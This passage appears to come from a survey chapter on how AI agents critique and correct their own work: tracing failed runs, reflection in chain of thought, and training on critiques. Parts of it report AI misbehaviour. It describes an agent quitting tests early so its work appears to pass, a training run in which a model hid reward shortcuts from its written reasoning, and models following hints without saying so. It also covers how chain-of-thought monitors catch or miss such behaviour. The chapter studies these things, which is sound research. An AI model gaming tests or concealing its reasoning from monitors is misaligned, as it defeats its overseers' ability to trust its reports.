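No whole number of cases out of 35 comes to 33% or 61%, so Madaan and colleagues must have left some cases out or averaged the two tasks. They also list no failures in which the critic missed the error, although ChatGPT's critiques had missed most of the errors in its math answers. Either the sample contained few such failures or the researchers counted them under another heading.

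The corrector may fail more often than the 6% suggests. When a critique was wrong, the reader blamed the critique and never learned whether the corrector could have carried out a right one. Having equal numbers of successes and failures can also make the corrector look more reliable than it would be in normal use. Suppose that only 10 revisions in 100 normally succeed. By these percentages, about 6 of the 10 successes and 5 of the 90 failures would have had good critiques, so the corrector would succeed with only about half of the good critiques, which is much closer to the results of the replacement experiments.

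Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often ignored even oracle feedback when acting as the corrector, either repeating its earlier output or inventing a conversation.

### Tracing a failed run back to its origin

An agent's run can last hundreds of steps, with critiques and corrections scattered throughout. For example, a coding agent might see a failed test, write a guess about the cause, edit a file, and return to the same fault 20 steps later. A reader has to find the relevant steps before judging any critique.

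Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, worked out a procedure for this. They collected runs by five models in four agent frameworks and kept 3,326 of 7,936 after removing broken, incomplete and trivial ones. The researchers labelled the runs themselves, with access to the reference solutions and the environments in which the agents had worked. For a failed run, they followed these steps:

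1. Assign every step to a stage: checking the environment, installing software, inspecting and debugging, patching, or verifying.
2. Start from the failing test and find the step that produced the error.
3. Ask which earlier decision led to that step, and repeat until the preceding steps contain no error or have nothing to do with the failure.
4. Mark the earliest decision in the chain as the *error-critical step*, and record its type, such as an edit in the wrong place, a wrong hypothesis or a misread test result.

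If several stages contain error-critical steps, the earliest stage counts as responsible. Annotators blamed the agent for outside problems, such as a network timeout, only if it could have avoided them. They marked ambiguous steps as incorrect, which probably makes agents look somewhat worse than they were. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and their agreement on the error-critical step reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. That is good agreement for such long records, though some of it may come from hindsight shared by people who know the reference solution.

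CodeTracer is a program that automates the search. It converts an agent's log into a tree in which steps that only inspect something, such as reading a file, stay at the same level, and steps that change the code or the environment open a new branch. A model then uses the tree to pick out suspicious stages and look up the evidence. Li and colleagues compare the set of steps it flags, $P$, with the set the annotators marked, $G$:

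$$\text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With CodeTracer, three models reached $F_1$ scores of 46% to 48%, compared with 16% to 19% when they read the raw log. The tree made the largest difference, raising GPT-5's score from 29% to 48%. Even then, GPT-5's precision was 45% and its recall 51%, so more than half of the steps it flagged were false alarms, and it missed about half of the steps it should have flagged. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

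Li and colleagues also compared solved and unsolved runs. Ineffective steps made up 22% of the solved runs and 40% of the unsolved ones, while correct changes made up 30% and 21%, respectively. The share of useful exploration was only slightly lower in the unsolved runs. They call this an evidence-to-action gap, in which agents find the relevant information but don't turn it into the right change.

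This resembles a corrector ignoring a good critique, but the step counts can't establish that. An agent may open the right file and misunderstand it, which would make the diagnosis wrong. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the agent's written account of what it found. Unsolved runs will also contain fewer correct changes almost by definition.

### Following an error to the end of the run

Long runs contain many mistakes, and agents repair most of them. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Excluding the one critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 205 of the remaining 331 (62%), while 104 (31%) persisted to the end and 22 (7%) were never repaired but did no harm. In one harmless error, an agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count.

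The annotators had to cite the step that repaired an error or the later step that still relied on it, but their agreement on what became of each error was only 0.378 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Qi and colleagues write that they kept a label only when all three annotators agreed, yet the three categories account for all 331 errors, which isn't possible with so much disagreement. They must have settled some cases another way, so the 62% is a rough figure.

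The paper defines the *critical error* as the earliest *decisive error* in a run. A step contains a decisive error if replacing it with a correct step, and letting the rest of the run unfold correctly, would have turned failure into success. Taken literally, this definition would select almost any early slip, because a run that unfolds correctly from then on succeeds. Annotators follow narrower and more sensible instructions. They must have explicit evidence of the mistake, exclude errors that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome, and choose the earliest error that remains. Nobody reran the agents, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened.

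Qi and colleagues labelled 486 failed runs this way, 400 from simulated customer service and 86 from software engineering. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software, where runs averaged about 120 steps. The software figure overstates agreement, because the annotators started with 110 software runs and Qi and colleagues dropped those on which no two people chose the same step.

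The annotators also saw suggestions from three models, which may have made their answers more alike. Those models were given details of the failure, such as which tests had failed, and these details seem to matter a great deal. With them, GPT-5.4's choice of step matched the final label in 56% of the software runs, compared with 10% when it was given only the run and the fact that it had failed. Part of that gap may come from annotators following GPT-5.4's suggestions, but the gap is still a good reason to store test results alongside the agent's own text.

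#### How TrajDebug classifies errors

The automated method, TrajDebug, first looks for mismatches between something the agent wrote or did and something it should have respected, such as an instruction or an earlier result. It discards any mismatch for which it can't quote both sides. It then groups mismatches that concern the same instruction or fact, and sorts each group by whether the agent resolved the error and whether the error affected the outcome.

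| | No mark on the outcome | Mark on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Clean resolution | Costly resolution |
| Not resolved | Latent active | Manifest active |

A long resolution is one that took more than half of the run. A model chooses among the only remaining candidates, the errors in the right-hand column.

#### A run that failed at step 25

In one 49-step run from the paper, Qwen3-Max handled an airline customer's request. The customer wanted to move both flights in a booking by a day and to consider business class, with up to 200 dollars to spend. The airline requires all flights in a booking to be in the same cabin.

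The agent moved the flights. It then worked out that upgrading both to business class would cost 408 dollars, and the customer asked about upgrading only the outbound flight. At step 25 the agent replied that this would cost 152 dollars and fit the budget, which was wrong because the policy forbids upgrading only one of the flights. At step 27 it submitted the change. The booking system priced both flights as business class, for a total of 725 dollars, and the payment failed because the gift card didn't hold enough. The agent tried another gift card, then other ways of paying, and finally transferred the customer to a human.

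TrajDebug found 15 mismatches and grouped them into nine errors. Five of these were cleanly resolved. In one, for example, a flight search ignored the customer's preferred hours, but a suitable option followed. The other four errors remained as candidates.

| First step | Error | State |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Leaves a 30-dollar insurance fee out of the calculations | Costly resolution |
| 25 | Offers to upgrade only one flight | Manifest active |
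| 33 | Proposes a split payment that the system doesn't support | Manifest active |
| 39 | Retries a gift card that has already failed | Manifest active |

The method chose step 25, as the annotators had. The fee error came earlier but didn't make the upgrade impossible, and the payment errors arose only because the agent was trying to carry out a forbidden plan. CodeTracer's backward procedure would reach the same step by tracing from the hand-off back to the failed payments, then to the invalid request, and then to the offer.

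But the same record contains a failed self-correction that the label "step 25" leaves out. After the payment failed, the agent had good evidence that something was wrong. It wrongly diagnosed the means of payment as the problem and, consistent with that diagnosis, changed it. A developer could try either to prevent the bad offer or to make the agent read the failed payment correctly and withdraw the offer. Because annotators always choose the earliest error, they blame the action even when a better critique could still have saved the run.

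#### Accuracy

TrajDebug picked exactly the right step in 34.1% of cases, averaged over seven sets of runs. With a plain prompt, the same underlying model reached 25.7%, and the best of the seven models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 31.3%. On the long software runs, TrajDebug was right in 21 of 86 cases, compared with 15 for the plain prompt and 14 for TrajDebug without the stage that sorts errors by state. Tracking which errors the agent repaired therefore seems to help, but automatic diagnosis of long runs is still usually wrong.

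### Checking and revising inside one chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long *chain of thought*, or working text, before they give a final answer. They often reach an answer in this text, write something like "let me check", and continue. Critique and correction are then mixed in the same text, and the reader has to separate them afterwards.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to mark each line where the reasoning arrived at a candidate answer, and called the text between two candidates a reflection. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. The study covered eight models and five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 solutions from each model.

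More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, whether right or wrong. Those that corrected a wrong answer were mostly under 2% of the total. The rest made a right answer wrong or replaced one wrong answer with another. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% understates how often models repair wrong answers, because most reflections start from an answer that is already right. If a model's first candidate is right 80% of the time and reflection adds 3 points, it has repaired at least 15% of its errors. Models also reflected more on easy problems, which adds to the number of confirmations. The method covers only what happens after the first full answer. If a model corrects a mistake partway through a calculation, before reaching any answer, the repair counts as ordinary reasoning. The study therefore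 shows that reflection after the first full answer seldom changes it, but can't show how much self-correction happens earlier.

Kang and colleagues also tried cutting the reflections short once a plausible answer had appeared. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9%. That loss, which they present as small, is about as large as the whole benefit they measured from reflection.

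In a training experiment, the researchers trained two smaller models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflections for only 0.3. Training on examples with more checking therefore helped, but did little to teach the models to correct themselves.

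*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) takes a causal approach that doesn't depend on finding candidate answers. It gives each step in a chain of thought a True Thinking Score, which measures how much the step contributes to the model's final answer. The paper calls a step "decorative" if it looks useful but has almost no effect. Across eleven models, decorative steps were mixed in with steps that mattered. For Kimi-K2.6, from the largest class of models in the study, over 30% of steps on the MATH benchmark scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left performance largely intact.

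A passage in a chain of thought that reads like the discovery of an error may have had no effect on the answer, so readers should be careful about treating the chain of thought as a record of critique and correction. Checking is still worthwhile because it does find an error in a few cases, and when it finds none, it should leave the answer alone.

### Does the critique report what drove the correction?

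Reading a trace as an explanation assumes that the written critique reflects what led the model to its correction. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this assumption for reasoning in general by slipping hints about the answer into questions and looking for cases where the model changed its answer to match. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about one in four of these cases.

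A later replication with several models, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compares two kinds of hint. A simple hint gives a wrong answer outright, for instance in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gives a rule that the model must work through to get the answer. All the models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. With complex hints, they picked the hinted answer hardly more often than they did with no hint.

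This may mean that models can leave an influence out of their written reasoning only when they don't need to work through it there. If so, a critique of an obvious slip may only justify a correction the model would have made anyway, while a critique that works out a difficult fault is more likely to have been needed. That would fit the earlier finding that stronger correctors depend less on critiques. But the models rarely followed the complex hints, so there was little influence to leave out, and the experiment is only weak evidence that models report difficult reasoning honestly.

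Reading the reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which uses 13 evaluations, found that longer chains of thought make a model easier to monitor. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which an agent quit tests early to make its work appear to pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

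How informative a trace is depends partly on how the model was trained. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju found that one common kind of reinforcement learning makes written reasoning more faithful with some training data but not with other data. A small training run at Google showed that training can also make it less faithful.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes the run, which put training pressure directly on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts to earn reward and whether its reasoning mentioned them. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of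 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it openly mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention shortcuts less often.

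Google studied shortcuts, not critiques, but the same pressure could affect an action-critique-correction trace. If a reward penalises a model for admitting certain faults, the model may stop writing about them but keep committing them. Another difficulty is that the newest models can do more without writing anything down. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports this of GPT-6 Astra and quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

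### Testing a reading by replay

What a reader gets from a trace, then, is a hypothesis about the cause. The way to test it is to replay the run from the suspected step with one item changed. Let $s_t$ be the saved state of the run just before step $t$, $x_t$ the step as the agent took it, and $x_t'$ the changed version. The effect of the change is

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid s_t,\,x_t')-\Pr(\text{success}\mid s_t,\,x_t)$$

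Both probabilities have to come from several replays, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any change.

For the airline run, one test would replace the offer at step 25 with a statement that both flights must be in the same cabin. Another would keep the offer but insert a correct diagnosis after the payment failed at step 27. If the agent succeeded in both tests, a developer could prevent the failure by fixing either the offer or the critique. If it succeeded only in the first, a correct diagnosis would not be enough for it to recover from the bad offer.

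The published replays are less precise than this. Li and colleagues had agents retry failed tasks with CodeTracer's diagnosis as a hint. Every model solved some of them within the original budget, though that didn't include the 5,200 to 8,400 tokens used for the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues did much the same with TrajDebug, using GLM-5.1 as the agent. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of tasks.

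| Tasks | Failed at first | Solved after self-reflection | Solved after plain diagnosis | Solved after TrajDebug's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Retail, 114 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Software, 100 | 28 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

TrajDebug's diagnoses led to 28 recoveries out of 57, compared with 24 for a plain prompt and 20 for general self-reflection. This order is consistent with better diagnoses helping, but the four extra recoveries over the plain prompt could easily be due to chance. The comparison also didn't include a rerun without advice, so some of the 28 might have succeeded anyway.

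Even a larger gain would not confirm that the diagnosis identified the right step, because the agent restarted the whole task with new advice in its instructions, which could have changed any of its decisions. These experiments test whether a diagnosis is useful as advice, and the Self-Refine cases showed that a partly wrong diagnosis can still help. Testing whether a diagnosis is true requires keeping everything before the suspected step the same. That is practical with a simulated airline or a copy of a code repository, but much harder once an agent has sent an email or charged a real customer.

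## Training on critiques and corrections

A developer who trains a model on its own revisions must determine which part of each run caused its success or failure. A replay answers this question for a single run, but training raises it thousands of times. *Credit assignment* means deciding which part of a generated sequence a training reward should strengthen or weaken. Mistakes in credit assignment are hard to undo because training changes the model's weights, whereas a developer can delete a bad note that an agent has stored for later tasks.

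In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes text from high-scoring responses more likely. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives the direction of the update as

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $J$ is the average reward that training tries to raise. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ sets how far the update raises or lowers the probability of that token. In principle each token could have its own advantage, but there is usually only one score for the whole response. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of responses to the same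 task and gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's score, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model tries the *hypochlorite* sorting problem four times, each time writing its action, critique and correction in one stream, and only one attempt ends in the right answer. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so every token of the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of the others gets −0.58. Training therefore strengthens the successful attempt's critique even if the model blamed the wrong step and reached the right answer by luck. It also weakens any correct critique that the model wrote in a failed attempt and then ignored. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a database query selected one wrong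 column but training still credited the whole query.

Over many samples these mistakes partly average out. If true critiques lead to right corrections more often than false ones do, training will strengthen them more often. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this, in which successes and failures push the text they share in opposite directions, so most of the credit stays with text specific to the successes. A single final reward is therefore a noisy but usable signal of what helps. It is a much worse signal of what is true, because true and false critiques earn the same reward when a strong corrector would fix the answer with or without help. When all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

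### Imitating an expert's critiques and corrections

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses the text that the model learns to write and doesn't have to infer from a final score which part was good. Zeng and colleagues used the records described earlier of an expert model critiquing and correcting a student agent's mistakes. The students were three Gemma 4 models and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The expert was Gemma 4 31B, which was also the largest student, so in that case the model critiqued its own runs.

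Zeng and colleagues compared four ways of training on the wrong turns. Let $h$ be the history of the run, $a$ the wrong action, $\rho$ a fixed message that the action was wrong, with a request for an explanation and a new action, $c$ the critique, and $\tilde a$ the corrected action.

| Condition | Input | Text to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | $h$ | $\tilde a$ |
| Critique only | $h, a, \rho$ | $c$ |
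| Correction only | $h, a, \rho$ | $\tilde a$ |
| Critique and correction | $h, a, \rho$ | $c, \tilde a$ |

The tasks were airline and retail customer service from the benchmark τ²-Bench, and shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to buy a product that meets a request. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agents completed.

| Task and student | Untrained | Action only | Critique only | Correction only | Both |
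|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| Service, Nemotron | 47.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 61.0 |
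| WebShop, Nemotron | 24.3 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 58.9 |

Training on both critiques and corrections beat action-only training in all eight cases, by 8.4 points on average. Without Nemotron's 27.3-point gain in WebShop, the average is 5.6. Critique-only training also beat correction-only training every time, by 1.5 to 17.7 points, even though it never showed the agent a corrected action for a mistake. At test time the agents had no expert and were not asked for critiques, so learning to explain old mistakes improved their ordinary actions.

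The comparison is well controlled, because all four conditions use the same student runs and expert notes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis. A critique that names the rule an agent broke often implies what the agent should have done, and it may also give the model more text to learn from. Training on critiques of other runs would separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra text. Kim and colleagues used shuffled critiques for this purpose in their revision experiments, but Zeng and colleagues didn't try them in training.

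The expert also had information that the student lacked, such as the reference actions and the scoring criteria. When the expert did not have this information, the three smaller students' success in customer service fell by 7.5 points on average. Gemma 4 E2B reached 34.2% and E4B 44.7%, slightly worse than after action-only training with the fully informed expert. So a poorly informed critique can be a worse training target than a well-informed correction with no explanation. The gains of Gemma 4 31B, which criticized itself, also depended on this information. They are evidence that a model can learn from explaining its faults when it has the answers, but they provide little evidence about whether it could find those faults alone.

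Imitating the expert's runs was less reliable. In WebShop, it lowered the three smaller students' success rates to between 15% and 19%, below their untrained scores, because they learned to keep searching and often ran out of turns without buying anything. In customer service, it worked slightly better than critique training for the two small Gemma models and worse for Nemotron. Critique training starts from the student's own mistakes, which probably explains why it never failed as badly.

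A second round of critique training, with new runs and critiques, raised all four WebShop scores, by an average of 5.3 points. In customer service, it lowered the self-criticizing Gemma 4 31B's score from 69.4% to 65.4%, close to its starting score. Zeng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Nemotron after critique training. In this single case study, the resulting model scored about 5 points higher on held-out customer service tasks than models whose reinforcement learning started from the untrained model or from one trained to imitate the expert.

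### Four ways to reward a critique

An expert that knows the answers isn't always available, and few tasks have a detector like the one that labelled errors for the image critic in *LEDGE*. The alternative is to reward a critique based on the correction that follows it.

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, use the success rate of the corrections. In their method, SCOP, a model writes a first answer, a critique, and then $n$ separate corrections from that critique. Each part has its own reward:

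$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a right first answer}\\[2pt] \dfrac{m}{n}+h(c) & \text{for a critique}\\[4pt] 1+\alpha & \text{for a right correction}\end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the number of right corrections and $\alpha$ is a bonus. The term $h(c)$ is −1 if hand-written rules detect a hallucination in the critique, and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers and wrong corrections earn nothing. Because each critique gets several corrections, one careless correction no longer removes all the reward for good advice. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) similarly scores the instructions an agent writes for itself by rerunning the previous batch of tasks under the new instructions and averaging the rewards.

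In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a model that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and retries once. If the retry succeeds, the update rewards only the reflection, by setting the advantage of every other token to zero.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, also check the critique itself. A weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. A critique enters the training data only if

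$$r_{\text{out}}\cdot r_{\text{rub}}=1$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the revision is right and $r_{\text{rub}}$ is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. Jin and colleagues argue that the outcome alone would let through vague or irrelevant critiques that had nothing to do with the improvement.

Writing tasks have no answer key, so Kim and colleagues use a judge model that reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the corrector followed the critique, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether everything stayed faithful to the task. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called the TAIScore, which is used as the reward.

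#### A case in which the rewards disagree

For the sorting problem with the wrong answer *credulity, phone, ponderosa*, the corrector might write four corrections from each of three critiques (these counts are invented). The single retry and the two-part check use only the first correction.

| Critique | Right corrections | Single retry | Success rate | Right revision and relevant critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
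| "Step 4 has lost *hypochlorite*. Put it back after *credulity*." | 3 of 4, but not the first | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Step 2 leaves out a word." | 2 of 4, including the first | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "The answer is *credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa*." | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, if the judge accepts a bare answer as guidance |

The single retry rewards the false critique but not the true one. The success rate ranks them correctly but requires four corrections per critique. The two-part check keeps the false critique out of the training data, but it also excludes the true one. A TAIScore judge that read the first corrections would probably score both critiques low, because it should find the true one valid but not followed and the false one invalid.

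A critique that only states the correct answer earns the highest success rate, although it doesn't diagnose the error. A critic trained on success rates alone could therefore learn to just solve the problem itself. This may not hurt accuracy, but its critiques would be poor records of what went wrong.

None of these rewards subtracts the corrector's success rate without a critique. If the corrector succeeds half the time unaided, the false critique receives a reward of 0.5 without improving the result. This baseline matters less when training compares several critiques of the same answer, because it is the same for all of them. But the comparison can't show whether all of the critiques were worse than no critique.

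### Results of rewarding critiques

In the fairest test of SCOP, Bao and colleagues removed the critique reward. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems fell from 68.8% to 64.2% for DeepSeek-Math-7B and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Generating more critiques during training helped more than generating more corrections. Qwen2.5-7B reached 81.1% with 16 critiques per answer and 4 corrections per critique, but 78.3% with 4 critiques per answer and 16 corrections per critique.

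Bensal and colleagues tested small models on APIGen, which requires calling a software tool with exactly the right inputs, and on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers into an equation with a given result. The table shows some of the results as percentages of tasks solved. The second-try percentages include tasks solved on either attempt.

| Model and test | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
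|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, APIGen | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, APIGen | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, APIGen | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

Most of each model's gain appears on the first try, before the model has written any reflection, even though training rewarded only the reflections. Bensal and colleagues suggest that better reflections improve reasoning in general. Rewarding only the critique also changes how the model answers, because the same weights produce both.

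In all ten combinations of model and task, training also raised the share of failures that the retry repaired, for example from 4.5% to 15.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and from 17.1% to 19.8% for Llama on APIGen. A verifier decides which tasks to retry, so revision can't damage a right answer here. The main results compare trained models only with untrained ones. Showing that rewarding reflections works better than rewarding right answers would also require a comparison with a model that received the same amount of training with a reward for right answers.

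Jin and colleagues trained a strong model to make the same predictions without a critique as it would with the critique in its input. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to that level. On 121 science questions from GPQA, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. Jin and colleagues report the peaks, which overstates the GPQA result because the best of ten checkpoints usually reflects some luck. Their filter checks both relevance and outcome, but they didn't train with either check alone, so the value of adding the relevance check is untested.

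A test without training suggests that the quality of the critique matters, at least on some tasks. Jin and colleagues reused one critique across 16 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On the hardest GPQA questions, the model solved 92.4% with a critique that had earlier led to a wrong answer being corrected, 87.4% with a random critique, and 83.3% with one that had earlier led to a right answer being made wrong. It solved 83.8% without critiques or revision. On IFEval, even critiques that had earlier made right answers wrong gave 88.0%, compared with 77.8% for no revision, so much of the benefit there apparently came from having a second pass.

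#### Training the critic and the writer in turn

Kim and colleagues also used the revisions to train the writer. For each first draft, the critic wrote four critiques, the writer revised the draft once from each, and the TAIScores determined which critiques to reinforce. The writer then learned to prefer successful revisions to its own first drafts. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B wrote first drafts on WritingBench after training on revisions guided by each critic.

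| Critic | Score |
|---|---|
| None, writer untrained | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 75.41 |
| Trained on critique quality alone | 75.18 |
| Trained on improvement of the draft alone | 75.63 |
| Trained on TAIScore | 75.96 |
| Trained on TAIScore, in three alternating rounds with the writer | 76.72 |

A critic with no special training provided 3.08 of the 4.39 points gained. TAIScore, which rewards validity, adherence and improvement together, added only 0.33 points over rewarding improvement alone, and alternating the training added another 0.76. TAIScore's advantage was larger, at 0.67 points, when the writer only revised its drafts and had not yet been trained itself.

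The trained-critic conditions used the same numbers of training tasks and preference pairs, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Each score is an average over three sets of outputs from the same trained model, so the small spread doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. However, in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, a majority of annotators also preferred the alternating version on 36 prompts and the version trained in one stage on 5.

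The missing control is a writer trained on revisions made without critique. Qwen3-8B could improve its drafts by nearly a point by revising them without critique, and filtering out the unsuccessful revisions might have left decent training data.

A critic also did worse when it was trained for a different corrector. Kim and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter critic to guide the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, then used it to train the Qwen3-8B writer. The writer scored 74.62, lower than with the untrained gpt-oss-120B as critic. Together with the comparison of critic sizes, this is good evidence that a critique has to suit the corrector to be useful.

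### Pointing to an error and explaining it

A critique can point to the place where the work goes wrong, and it can explain the fault. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured what each contributes to training by *self-distillation*, the general method behind the training by Jin and colleagues. One model plays both student and teacher. The student writes a solution. The teacher computes the probability of each of its tokens with extra information $b$ in its input, such as a reference solution:

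$$\Delta_t=\log P(y_t\mid x,b,y_{<t})-\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the solution before that token. A negative value means the extra information makes the student's token less likely, so a good training signal should be negative where the student goes wrong. The teacher's predictions as a whole should also shift more at errors than elsewhere.

Maniparambil and colleagues located errors in wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. They then measured the difference, in standard deviations, between the signal after the first error and the signal after sound sentences in the same solution. On the logic puzzles, the reference solution gave Qwen3-1.7B almost no usable signal, with a shift in predictions of −0.17 and a change for the student's tokens of +0.11, both in the wrong direction. With critiques that GPT-5.2 wrote after reading the same reference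 solution, the figures were +0.75 and −0.62.

The researchers' explanation is that finding a mistake requires a search. A teacher that only computes probabilities never does that search, even when it is given the right solution. A critic does, and its critique then shows the teacher what to look for.

Each critique consisted of a quotation from the faulty step and a reason. With the quotation alone, the predictions still shifted strongly at the error, but the change for the student's tokens shrank from −0.62 to −0.16. With a larger teacher it became +0.21, which would train the model toward its mistake. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the quotation shows where the error is and the reason shows how to correct it. The evidence for the quotation's role is weaker, because the predictions still shifted by +0.48 at the error with the reason alone. Explaining a mistake presumably also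 reveals where it is.

In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the residue of $\sin(1/z)$, a quantity from complex analysis that equals 1 here, and answered 0. In its self-critique, the model correctly explained that the residue is 1, but it quoted only its conclusion and part of its instructions, so the quotations didn't point to any step of its reasoning.

In small experiments, the researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. With GRPO alone, it scored 50.9%. Adding the critique signal raised the score by 5.5 points, about as much as the 5.8 points from an established method based on the reference solution. Using both signals gave 60.6%, or 59.3% when Olmo was its own critic. Writing its critiques took only 6% of the training time, though it too had the reference solution while writing them.

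Critiques should be most valuable when every attempt fails, because GRPO then gets no learning signal. In a pilot with four puzzles, each of which a related model had failed 64 times, critique training led to solutions for two that were never solved with GRPO alone. This is promising but very little evidence, and the larger experiment doesn't add to it because its critic only criticized wrong solutions from groups that also contained a right one.

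### Learning to revise without a critique

A model can also learn to revise without writing a critique. In 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained Google's Gemini models to do this with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. After its first solution, the model received a fixed prompt with a warning that there might be an error and an instruction to rewrite the solution.

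*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* begins with supervised training on stored revisions. The results are a warning for anyone who plans to save traces and train on them later. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH.

| Training data | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| The model's own successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 |
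| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| The same pairs, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 |

In the last row, revision did not change whether any answer was correct. Kumar and colleagues call this *behavior collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely change it. They also found a *distribution shift*. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones, because its mistakes had changed.

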